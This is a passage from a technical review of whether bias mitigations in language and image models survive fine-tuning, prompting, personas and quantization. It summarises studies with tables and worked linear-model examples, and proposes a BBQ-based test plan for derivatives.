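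Here σ turns the score w · x into a probability. Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so each update is a multiple of an input the model has just seen. After any amount of training on inputs x₁ to x_n, the weights are therefore

w_new = w_old + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n

for some numbers c₁ to c_n. Now take any direction v at right angles to all the new inputs, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for each of them. Multiplying both sides by v gives

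v · w_new = v · w_old

Fine-tuning has not changed the model's sensitivity to v. Such directions always exist when there are fewer new examples than inputs per example, as in the case Salman and colleagues consider.

Suppose a model scores job applications using two inputs. The first is relevant experience, and the second is 1 if the application mentions a women's organisation and 0 if it doesn't. The released model has weights (1, −0.5), so it deducts half a point for the mention. A mitigated version has weights (1, 0).

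A firm fine-tunes the model on applications of the form (1, 0) that it has scored 2. For simplicity, training minimises half the squared error, so each update is −η × (w · x − y) × x. The released model predicts 1, so its error is −1. With η = 0.5, the first step adds 0.5 × (1, 0) to the weights, changing them from (1, −0.5) to (1.5, −0.5). The next step gives (1.75, −0.5), and training approaches (2, −0.5). The deduction for mentioning a women's organisation stays at 0.5 because no application in the data mentioned one.

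The table gives the weights that training approaches from either starting point, with four different sets of data:

| New examples and their scores | From the released model (1, −0.5) | From the mitigated model (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) scores 2 | (2, −0.5) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) scores 2; (1, 1) scores 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) scores 2; (1, 1) scores 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) scores 2 | (1.75, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.5) |

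Salman and colleagues made this argument about biases. Their result suggests, though they did not test this, that a mitigation also persists only where the new data do not counteract it. In the first row, the mitigation survives for the same reason the deduction does. In the second row, the firm's old managers marked down applicants who mentioned a women's organisation, and the mitigation disappears completely. The final model is then twice as biased as the one the upstream developer set out to fix. In the third row, the firm's scores are fair, and even the unmitigated model loses its bias.

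In the last row, every application mentions a women's organisation and every score is fair, yet the mitigated model ends up favouring such applications by half a point. Training had to raise the score from 1 to 2, and the data didn't show which of the two inputs should account for the increase. So data from only one group can undo a mitigation even when the scores are fair.

Real networks have many layers, which complicates the analysis. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the case of two linear layers. The first is a matrix B that turns the inputs into features, and the second is a list of weights v that turns the features into a score, v · Bx. Training again leaves B unchanged in directions that the new inputs don't cover, but it changes v, which is used to score every input.

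Some mitigations are more robust to fine-tuning than others. Suppose that mentioning a group adds 0.3 to one feature and subtracts 0.3 from another. With weights v = (1, 1), the two effects cancel and the model looks unbiased. If fine-tuning changes v to (2, 1), the mention adds 0.3 to the score. If the upstream developer had instead removed the mention's effect on both features, no change to v could bring it back while those features stayed the same. A developer who tests only the finished classifier can't distinguish effects that cancel from effects that were removed.

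The exact result also depends on plain gradient updates. Most people fine-tune language models with the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so can move weights in directions outside the span of the data. The linear case is therefore best treated as a guide to which biases and mitigations are likely to last.

### Why the three results differ

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, partly because the teams tested different mitigations. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model to do a task without a biased cue. Steed and colleagues removed one set of directions from the word embeddings, which left many other clues to gender, and then gave the model data in which those clues were useful. Steed and colleagues see their results as broadly supporting Jin and colleagues, since fine-tuning could partly overwrite what the model had learned before in both experiments.

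The similarity of the tasks also matters. Jin and colleagues saw the clearest benefit when both stages used posts from the same source, and the least benefit when the model moved from an occupation task to a pronoun task. An upstream developer who knows that many customers will build content filters can train the mitigation on a similar task, but preparing for unknown tasks is much harder.

Training more layers gives the new data more influence, whether it reduces bias or increases it. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained every layer of their image models and found that small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited bias. They attribute Salman and colleagues' different conclusion to the use of frozen layers. That fits the yellow-square results, where balanced data worked only when the whole network was trained. *Bias after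 Prompting* (2025) found that when a developer prompts a model without training it, the bias in its answers correlates moderately to strongly with the base model's bias.

Wang and Russakovsky's experiments also suggest roughly how much fine-tuning data it takes to remove inherited bias. They pretrained one model to recognise gender and others to recognise less gendered features such as hats, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 images to detect 11 other attributes. The gender model ended up more biased than the others on four attributes and no more biased on the other seven. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was hard to see, when it was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The difference between the pretrained models disappeared after about 512 images for earrings but took about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

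In one data set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising that share to 30% in the fine-tuning images reduced the difference in false positive rates between men and women from 0.46 to 0.27, with no loss of performance. At 40%, the difference fell to 0.05, with a small loss of performance. This is encouraging for a downstream developer who wants a fair model, but it also means that a similar shift in the other direction could bring a bias back.

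Finally, the teams measured different things. Steed and colleagues compared error rates on biographies like those in the fine-tuning data, where the new data's bias would show up most clearly. Salman and colleagues tested inputs missing from the new data, such as men's faces or yellow squares, because an old bias has the best chance of surviving there. A firm that fine-tunes a model on women's faces and tests it only on more women's faces will miss a bias against men. An audit of a derivative model therefore needs test items both from the new task and from outside what the fine-tuning data cover.

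The question is still open. The 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites all three teams. It says upstream mitigation is known to reduce bias transfer, based on Jin and colleagues' work, and calls for more research on it.

### Unlearning stereotypes before training a decision tool

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Developers today can build classifiers from chat models with billions of weights, and often train them with LoRA. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, tested whether a mitigation survives in that setting, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

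The researchers first made the models unlearn stereotypes about gender and money. A typical training question was "Who are wealthy?", with "men" as the stereotyped answer and "women" as the alternative. Ordinary unlearning went too far. Gemma had given the stereotyped answer a probability of 81%, and this fell to 0%, which reversed the bias. The team therefore added a penalty on any difference between the two answers:

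(P(stereotyped answer) − P(alternative answer))²

Two more terms rewarded the alternative answer and kept the model's other answers close to the original. With all four parts, the probability of the stereotyped answer ended between 45% and 53% in the three models.

They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA to make yes-or-no predictions from three standard datasets on employment, income and credit. They turned each person's record into text that included the person's sex. From each training run they kept the version with the highest accuracy and ignored fairness, which is how an accuracy-driven developer would choose. The table shows gaps before and after unlearning:

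| Model | Gap between the two answers | Income: demographic parity gap | Income: equalized odds gap | Employment: equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 |

Unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the gap between the answers, but after fine-tuning it had removed only 2% to 3% of the demographic parity gap on income and 7% to 11% of the equalized odds gap. In the income data, men are more likely than women to earn over $50,000, so an accurate classifier will predict high income for more men, whatever the base model learned. The prediction from the linear case is that the new data will outweigh the base model in this situation.

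The improvements were small but fairly consistent. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three measures, three datasets and three models. Demographic parity and equalized odds each improved in eight of nine cases. For each measure, that would happen only about 2% of the time if improvements and declines were equally likely. This calculation ignores the size of the changes and treats the nine cases as independent, although they share models and datasets.

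The credit results are hard to interpret because the fine-tuned classifiers may have been less accurate than approving everyone, and the fairness of such a classifier doesn't mean much. Llama became less fair on two of the three measures, and its equalized odds gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Phi-3 Mini's demographic parity gap fell from 0.138 to 0.070. After unlearning, the classifiers were right only 64% to 68% of the time. The original dataset has only 1,000 people, 700 of them good credit risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time unless the researchers changed that proportion.

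Arzaghi and colleagues got a more useful result when they froze the language model and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. On the employment data, unlearning alone reduced Llama's demographic parity gap from 0.084 to 0.071. Counterfactual augmentation of the training records without unlearning reduced it to 0.080, and the two together reduced it to 0.014. The other two models showed the same pattern. The upstream mitigation made the downstream one more effective here. The combination had no such advantage after LoRA training, so the result may depend on keeping the model frozen.

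### Freezing the mitigation during later training

If fine-tuning can wear away a mitigation, an obvious response is to exclude the mitigation from the fine-tuning. Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, tried this with BERT in two steps:

1. Upstream, they added a small module to the model and trained only that module, on text with gender or race words swapped.
2. Downstream, they froze the module and fine-tuned the rest of the model on an ordinary task.

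They wanted to prevent fairness forgetting, their term for when later training erases what a model learned from debiasing. The second step is the reverse of ordinary LoRA training.

The gains were modest and depended on the type of module. On occupation prediction, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 13.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 12.0 with a frozen prompt-tuning module, but 13.2 with an adapter and 13.7 with LoRA. On hate speech, all four types of module reduced the gap on real posts, from 1.01 to between 0.54 and 0.78. Ordinary fine-tuning had left almost no gap on template sentences (0.01). None of the modules reduced it further, and LoRA raised it to 0.12.

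One reason for the weak results is that freezing a module preserves its numbers but not necessarily its effect. A LoRA module adds the correction s·BA to the original weights W. If the developer freezes B and A and fine-tunes W, training adds a change ΔW, and for an input x that layer of the model computes

Wx + s·BAx + ΔWx

If a bias helps the model fit the new data, training can make ΔW cancel the module's correction. Freezing the module doesn't prevent this, because it only stops training from changing the module itself.

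Freezing more of the model doesn't reliably solve this. After their upstream mitigation, Jin and colleagues froze everything except the new final layer. For the model that moved from Stormfront to Gab, the template gap fell from 12.2 to 7.8, and performance dropped somewhat. For the model that moved from Gab to Stormfront, the gap rose from 6.9 to 8.2, and performance dropped sharply. In the dialect test, the share of tweets in African American English that the classifier accepted as harmless fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model can't adapt its features to the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

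A frozen module also works only if the downstream firm loads it, keeps it switched on and excludes it from training, and nothing in a downloaded model can force the firm to do so. If the upstream developer adds s·BA to W before release, the firm can't omit the module by accident, because it is no longer a separate file. But a firm that fine-tunes all the weights then can't freeze the correction separately, and a firm that trains its own LoRA module can still cancel it.

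Another option is to apply the correction after fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained debiasing weights on the base versions of Llama and Mistral and added them to the instruction-tuned versions, where they also reduced bias. The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased too, because it added the weights after fine-tuning and so didn't test whether they survive it. It does suggest that an upstream developer could publish a correction for customers to add to their finished models. A fairness-driven firm would probably use the correction and test the result. An accuracy-driven firm might use it if it came with clear instructions and didn't reduce accuracy, but a hostile firm would leave it out.

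## Testing chat models after ordinary fine-tuning and prompting

Most people who adapt a chat model don't intend to make it biased, and many aren't building a tool that judges people. A firm might fine-tune a model on customer conversations to improve its tone, or write a prompt that makes it a tutor. But a chat model answers questions on almost any subject, so training it on one subject can change its answers on others, including its answers about social groups that don't appear in the new data.

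### Fine-tuning on harmless conversations

Taraghi and colleagues tested this on the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, IA³, prompt-tuning and P-tuning. The last two methods don't use prompts that people write, so their results don't apply to ordinary prompting. The data came from two popular collections of filtered conversations, with about 20,800 examples from each.

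The team also varied the training objective, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and trained each combination three times. Of the 264 resulting models, ten produced unusable output and 19 had become too poor at conversation for bias test results to be very meaningful. Leaving these out may hide some of the worst results, though few people would use such models. The team tested the remaining 235 on a shortened version of BBQ with 15,876 questions.

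Fairness fell overall, with accuracy dropping significantly on both ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is the only correct answer, and disambiguated ones. On ambiguous questions, accuracy fell by at least 13 percentage points in the worst quarter of all results and by at least 30 points in the worst quarter of Llama results. Another 96 models trained on coding exercises also became significantly less accurate on ambiguous questions, so the new data doesn't have to be about people to reduce accuracy.

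One possible explanation is that both kinds of data consist of requests with helpful answers, which may teach a model to answer when it should say "unknown". This wouldn't explain why accuracy also fell on disambiguated questions, where the text contains the answer.

The bias score on ambiguous questions did not change significantly overall, which could easily mislead a developer. In a follow-up, the researchers reported average changes in accuracy and bias score across the four models for one training setting, which show roughly how the answers changed. If errors rise by E per 100 questions and the bias score times 100 rises by B, stereotyped answers rise by (E + B)/2 and anti-stereotyped ones by (E − B)/2. This assumes that every wrong answer names one of the two people in the question.

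| Method | Change in bias score | "Unknown" answers per 100 | Stereotyped answers per 100 | Anti-stereotyped answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA³ | 0.000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | +0.007 | −5.9 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| Prompt-tuning | −0.040 | −9.4 | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| P-tuning | −0.002 | −21.6 | +10.7 | +10.9 |

Prompt-tuning improved the models' bias score but added almost three stereotyped answers per 100 questions. P-tuning added nearly 11 and left the score almost unchanged.

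### Which models and methods held up

In the main experiment, IA³ caused no significant loss on any fairness measure. LoRA significantly reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions only, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning reduced it on both types.

IA³ may have done well partly because it hardly changed the models. In the setting shown in the table, its average effect was zero to three decimal places on all four fairness measures. When the researchers moved one of its sets of multipliers to a different internal signal, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by an average of 8.5 points. This difference couldn't have been statistically significant with only four models, because the lowest p-value the test can give for four pairs is 0.125. The researchers got exactly that value, which means all four models did worse with the second setting.

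Taraghi and colleagues found only 100 models on Hugging Face that used IA³, so the LoRA results matter most to an upstream developer.

Qwen was the most stable of the base models. It showed no significant change on any fairness measure, even though it started with the highest accuracy on ambiguous questions, 95%, and so had the most room to decline. Gemma also lost less accuracy on these questions than Llama did, but its accuracy had little room to drop because it started at 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers.

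The experiment can't establish that Alibaba's mitigation in Qwen's post-training data survived, because the four models differ in many other ways and there was no version of Qwen without the mitigation for comparison.

Accuracy fell in nearly every BBQ category, most of all in sexual orientation and nationality, which were among the fairest in the base models. In general, the categories that started out fairest lost the most. This is partly to be expected, since a category with 95% accuracy has more to lose than one with 40%, but a good score in the base model is still no reason to skip a category when testing derivatives. On disambiguated questions about race and disability, accuracy fell and bias rose, so the models relied more on stereotypes even when the text contained the answer.

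The training settings mattered less than the method and the base model. Direct preference optimization did less harm than supervised fine-tuning, and a lower learning rate helped preserve accuracy on ambiguous questions. The number of passes through the data and the choice of conversations had no consistent effect.

### Why a safety test isn't enough

Taraghi and colleagues also gave the models 330 harmful requests and recorded how often the responses were safe. Models that became safer also tended to become more accurate on BBQ, but changes in safety did not correlate significantly with changes in the bias score on ambiguous questions. The pattern varied between models, and Gemma tended to become more biased as it became safer and more useful.

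Llama was the safest of the four models before fine-tuning, and its safety stayed the most stable afterward. But it also had some of the largest drops in accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, which a developer who reran only the safety test would have missed.

### When acceptable data leads to biased answers

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something that is acceptable in one setting and discriminatory in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, using data about breeding and farming animals, where selecting by sex is normal. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write 1,000 questions and answers on the subject and 1,000 similarly worded questions about people.

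For example, one training question asked how a breeding coordinator should match or remove candidates when records mention their sex and kinship. The corresponding test question asked how a mentorship coordinator could prevent similar records from leading to discrimination. After fine-tuning four models on the animal data, the researchers had another model score the answers about people from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning conflict with human values. They counted scores of 70 or more as misaligned:

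| Model | Before fine-tuning | After animal data | After data on two unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% and 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% and 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% and 4.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% and 0.9% |

The unrelated subjects were keeping research data and describing dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs. The last column shows that not all acceptable fine-tuning data has this effect. The same pattern appeared less strongly in two other areas. Training on advice to keep research data led to bad advice about users' privacy, and training on descriptions of dangerous acts led to bad advice about physical safety.

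Training on the animal data barely changed scores on three general alignment tests. After training, no model gave misaligned answers to more than 3.3% of the questions on any test, compared with a high of 3.4% before. Filtering the training data wouldn't have helped either, since each answer was acceptable in its own context.

The rates of 29% to 51% come from test questions designed to resemble the training data, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer bad answers. When the researchers reworded the questions, the rates fell substantially for the two Qwen models but stayed well above their levels before fine-tuning. The judge also counted some answers that seem more confused than prejudiced. For example, one fine-tuned model's answer to the mentorship coordinator was that sex should affect eligibility only when it affects things like "reproductive status" or "safe pairing", which is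 bad advice for a mentoring scheme but looks like misapplied advice about livestock.

Bakman and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary data. From Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, they picked 391 examples that compare options and choose between them, such as which foods to eat on a keto diet. Models trained on these examples gave more misaligned answers about fairness between groups than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. One fine-tuned model recommended prioritising younger applicants when asked whether to prioritise younger or older ones in a fair hiring decision.

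### Why similar questions change together

A linear model, in which each training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, illustrates how this can happen. If the vector h represents a training question, the score for another question, represented by h′, changes by the same multiple of h · h′. If both vectors have length 1, the second question's score changes 80% as much as the first's when h · h′ is 0.8, but only 10% as much when it is 0.1.

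Bakman and colleagues found that the base models represented the paired questions similarly, and that fine-tuning shifted the representations in similar directions. To test whether such shifts can cause misaligned answers, they measured the average shift in the representations of the training questions and added it to the original model's representations of the test questions. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random shift.

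They also tried to make the two sets of questions less similar during fine-tuning by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the representation of each training question. This substantially reduced misaligned answers in most settings, which supports the explanation. However, the models learned the training data less well, which may account for some of the improvement. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning.

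### Remedies for context confusion

Mixing general safety examples into the training data, a common precaution, did not work reliably here. On the privacy task, the misalignment rate stayed high even with 4,000 safety examples added to the 1,000 training examples. On gender equality, general safety examples helped the Qwen3 models modestly but did not eliminate the problem.

Examples from the affected subject worked much better. Adding 25 good answers about gender equality between people eliminated the effect on that task. Privacy took 50 examples, and physical safety took 10 for the Llama models and 50 for the Qwen models. This method needs few examples, but the developer has to know which subject is at risk. For example, a firm that trains a model on livestock records may not think to add examples about mentoring.

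The researchers also tried to correct the finished models with prompts. Telling a model to distinguish carefully between contexts reduced misaligned answers on privacy by up to 6 percentage points, but sometimes increased them on the other two tasks. Putting a few good answers on the affected subject into the prompt almost eliminated the problem, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality.

### Derivatives made by prompting

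When a developer only writes a prompt, the model's biases largely remain. Mackraz and colleagues found that even when prompts asked for fair or for biased answers, each of their four models showed gender bias about occupations that correlated with its original bias at 0.92 or higher.

*Bias after Prompting*, a follow-up from the same team at Apple, covers many more prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the average difference between how often the model chooses an occupation for male and for female pronouns, and the correlation between these differences and those in its ordinary next-word probabilities.

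| Prompt | Average difference (percentage points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple-choice question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Added request to promote gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Model first explains which answers rely on stereotypes | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Model first answers with neutral placeholders for the original terms | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Added claim that reverses a stereotype, such as "most drummers are women" | 9.3 | −0.47 |

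Asking for equality barely helped. The placeholders worked well on this model, but the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the three others. The reversed claims reduced the average difference partly by creating a bias in the opposite direction, so they aren't a sensible mitigation.

Worked examples in the prompt can reduce the amount of bias without changing its pattern much. In a test of Llama 3 8B, the prompt included 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, and the occupations with the largest biases appeared most often. The average difference fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points, but the correlation was still 0.91.

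The team also tested other groups with BBQ questions. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socio-economic status, but as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The age figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from repeated runs on just two groups, old and not old. With only two groups, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the bias keeps its direction and the runs agree, even if the amount of bias changes a lot.

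### Giving the model a personality

Many products give a chat model a character. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether a kinder character makes GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 treat people more fairly. They wrote 12 personas, each high or low on one of six personality traits, such as honesty or agreeableness.

No persona systematically reduced stereotyped answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, and many increased them. On a scale from −100 to 100, Llama's bias score for physical appearance was 86.7 without a persona and 100 with a dishonest persona. The exact numbers are uncertain because the reported category scores are all multiples of about 3.3, which suggests that each category had only 30 questions.

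The researchers then had the models continue sentences about people from different groups, and measured how positive the text was. Personas often changed the tone for every group at once. If a friendly persona raises the average sentiment from 0.3 to 0.5 for one group and from 0.5 to 0.7 for another, the text is kinder but the gap is still 0.2. For each model, persona and type of group, Feng and colleagues calculated

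change = average gap between groups with the persona − average gap without it

Few of the 144 changes were statistically significant, and those went in both directions. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, an agreeable persona narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11, while an emotional one widened the gap between religious groups by 0.10. In a third test, of word associations, the models' stereotypes were very strong without a persona and barely changed with one.

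These were short descriptions of personality with no gender, race or name. Many commercial characters do have a social identity, and the experiment doesn't show how that affects bias.

### Why prompting seems to preserve bias better than fine-tuning

The strong correlations under prompting seem to conflict with Steed and colleagues' finding that changing a base model's bias had almost no effect on a fine-tuned occupation classifier. One difference is that their fine-tuning data had a strong gender pattern of its own, which could replace whatever the base model had learned. A prompt usually contains far less new information, and it doesn't change the weights that hold the old associations.

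*Bias after Prompting* also reports that adding a prompt barely changed Mistral 7B's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the inputs with and without the prompt contained the same test sentence.

Mismatched measures in the fine-tuning studies may explain much of the rest. The Apple team applied its single measure to two base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned. The correlation between the base and tuned versions was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average difference fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. So fine-tuning can preserve the pattern of a bias as closely as prompting does, at least when the new data doesn't teach the model a different pattern.

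Neither prompting study compared the same model with and without a built-in mitigation, so how well a mitigation holds up under prompting still needs a direct test.

### A test plan

An upstream developer should build a few typical derivatives before releasing a model. If possible, it should make the same derivatives from a checkpoint saved just before the mitigation. If both sets of derivatives end up equally biased, the mitigation hasn't lasted, even if the bias is low. The developer should train each of these variants three times with different random seeds:

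| Variant | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| LoRA with supervised fine-tuning on conversations, at a low and a high learning rate | This is the most common method, and a high learning rate tends to do more damage |
| LoRA with direct preference optimization | Shows whether a gentler training objective avoids the losses |
| LoRA on coding exercises | Detects losses from data that isn't about people |
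| LoRA on examples that sort or select things, such as animals or products | Tests for context confusion |
| Full fine-tuning on conversations, if affordable | Parameter-efficient methods may not show what happens when every weight can change |

The developer should also test the unmodified model with several prompts, including plain instructions, worked examples and a dishonest persona.

Each variant should answer both types of question in all nine BBQ categories. Sexual orientation and nationality need particular attention because accuracy fell most in those categories in the experiments by Taraghi and colleagues. Age and physical appearance also need it because accuracy there was lowest to begin with. The developer should write questions for the variant trained to sort things that replace the animals or products with people.

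The number of questions limits how small a change the test can detect. Suppose 10% of the answers switch into or out of the stereotyped category. The 95% margin of error for the net change, with n questions, is then about

1.96 × √(0.1 / n)

With 30 questions, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With 880, roughly the average number of ambiguous questions per category in the shortened BBQ, it is 2.1 points. The true margin is somewhat larger because many BBQ questions are variants of each other.

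There is no established threshold for blocking a release, so the developer has to choose one. These limits would be a reasonable start for a derivative, using the average of the three training runs:

- In any BBQ category, no more than three extra stereotyped answers per 100 ambiguous questions.
- In any category, a drop in accuracy of no more than five percentage points on either type of question.
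- No more than 10% misaligned answers to the questions that put people in place of animals or products.

The first two limits are strict. The average LoRA variant in the first table of this section gained 3.3 stereotyped answers per 100 and lost 5.9 points of accuracy, so it would fail both if those overall changes occurred in a single category. The third limit is well above the 5.3% that Bakman and colleagues found after unrelated training and well below the 29.2% they found in the least affected model after training on the animal data.

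A downstream developer whose derivative exceeds a limit should not release it yet. The developer can lower the learning rate, try preference training or add a few dozen good answers from the affected subject, then test again with new questions. An upstream developer whose trial derivatives fail may still have good reason to release the base model, but it should publish the failures and not claim that the mitigation survives fine-tuning.

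## Testing compressed and distilled copies

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization doesn't train a model on anything new, so any change in bias comes from storing the weights less precisely. Distillation and merging can both introduce bias from another model that nobody has checked for it.

### Rounding a weight

A common way to quantize a model is to divide its weights into small groups, often of 64, and allow each group only 2^b evenly spaced values, where b is the number of bits. The gap between neighbouring values is

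step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.07 to 0.14, and one of them is 0.033:

| Bits | Allowed values | Step | 0.033 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0008 | 0.0329 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the largest possible rounding error. One unusually large weight increases that error for its whole group. If the largest weight were 0.98 instead of 0.14, the 4-bit step would be 0.07 and the weight of 0.033 would round to 0.

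Suppose a mitigation had raised this weight from 0.030 to 0.033. In the original group, both numbers round to 0.028 at 4 bits, so rounding erases the correction to this weight. But if the mitigation raised another weight from 0.034 to 0.036, rounding would turn that into a jump from 0.028 to 0.042, seven times the intended change. Over many weights, these losses and exaggerations tend to balance out, so the correction survives on average, with added noise. The effect of the noise depends on how close the model was to giving a different answer.

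### Stereotyped answers at lower precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They used 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each version answered every question five times with slightly random sampling, for a total of 911,100 answers.

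They then took the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer from the 16-bit model and counted how many drew at least one at lower precision. The table also shows the rise in perplexity on ordinary text, where higher is worse:

| Model | New at 8 bits | New at 6 bits | New at 4 bits | New at 3 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |
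| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |

The abstract says perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the paper's table shows this only for Mistral.

Random sampling could produce some of these changes without any quantization, because a question that drew no stereotyped answer in five attempts might draw one on the sixth. The researchers didn't rerun the 16-bit models to measure this. However, the 8-bit figures contain the same random variation and never exceed 0.9%, so chance explains little of the change at 3 bits. The new answers were also consistent. The 3-bit models gave stereotyped answers 5.5% to 19.5% of the time across all the questions that had previously drawn none, which means the questions that changed drew one in about nine attempts out of ten.

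A model's overall loss of quality didn't predict how much worse it did on BBQ. At 3 bits, Qwen's perplexity rose more than twice as much as Mistral's, yet Mistral gave new stereotyped answers at three times Qwen's rate. Someone who checks a compressed copy only for fluency could easily miss these answers.

### Lost caution or returning stereotypes

Rath and Maliakkal argue that compression weakens a habit that models learn in post-training, that of withholding judgement when the evidence is missing. The models then fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. The first part of this explanation fits the averages across the three models well. The last column below follows from the other two, because every valid answer must be one of the three kinds:

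| Precision | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 76.4% | 17.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 bits | 63.1% | 24.2% | 12.7% |

The second part is less convincing. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points and anti-stereotyped ones by 6.6, which is about what one would expect if the models had started guessing. The BBQ bias score computed from these averages would be 0.114 before compression and 0.115 after.

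Among questions that had already drawn stereotyped answers at 16 bits, the share of such answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Rounding apparently disrupted learned stereotypes as well as learned caution. Stereotyped answers still increased overall because far more questions had started out without them. Some of those questions had drawn anti-stereotyped answers at 16 bits, so part of the increase may reflect a switch from one unfounded guess to another.

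Rath and Maliakkal tested only instruction-tuned models. Giving the same questions to each model's pretrained version would better test whether compression brings old stereotypes back. If it does, the 3-bit model's new answers should match the pretrained model's. Either way, anyone who uses the compressed copy gets a model that more often judges people without evidence.

### Uncertain answers change most

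*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights with 50 quantized versions on 13 bias tests. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the total score didn't change significantly. Where totals did change significantly, they were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

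Simple rounding to 8 bits significantly changed 2% of the bias measures, while the four 4-bit methods, which compress more, changed 9% to 13%. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones. On BBQ, the share of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in one 4-bit version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and the share about short people fell by 14.1 points in a 4-bit version of the largest.

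The best predictor of whether quantization changed an answer was the model's uncertainty beforehand. On most tests, fewer than 2% of confident answers changed, compared with 10% to 20% of uncertain ones. Rounding noise would be expected to produce this pattern. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, their log-probabilities differ by log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, so a disturbance of 0.1 in the wrong direction reverses the choice. At 95% and 5%, the difference is 2.94, and the same disturbance leaves the choice unchanged. When the researchers used preference training to make models less certain, quantization changed more answers.

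Several mitigations aim to give the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equal probability, but that is when a small disturbance most easily changes the model's answer. Training a model to prefer "unknown" by a wide margin should hold up better. On one test where the models chose "can't tell" with near certainty, fewer than 1% of answers changed. Hua and colleagues didn't compare mitigations, so a developer would have to check this by quantizing a model trained each way.

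### Open-ended text

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested larger and newer models: eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B at different precisions, six of Gemma-4-31B, and one of Bonsai-27B, which another company had retrained from Qwen3.6-27B to work at 1 bit. One test asked the models to continue articles that open with a stereotype. One article began with the complaint that parents who follow Cheondoism, a Korean religion, put their beliefs before their children's education. Full-precision Qwen wrote that this overlooked the religion's humanist history, while the 1-bit model added that many of the children showed signs of social anxiety.

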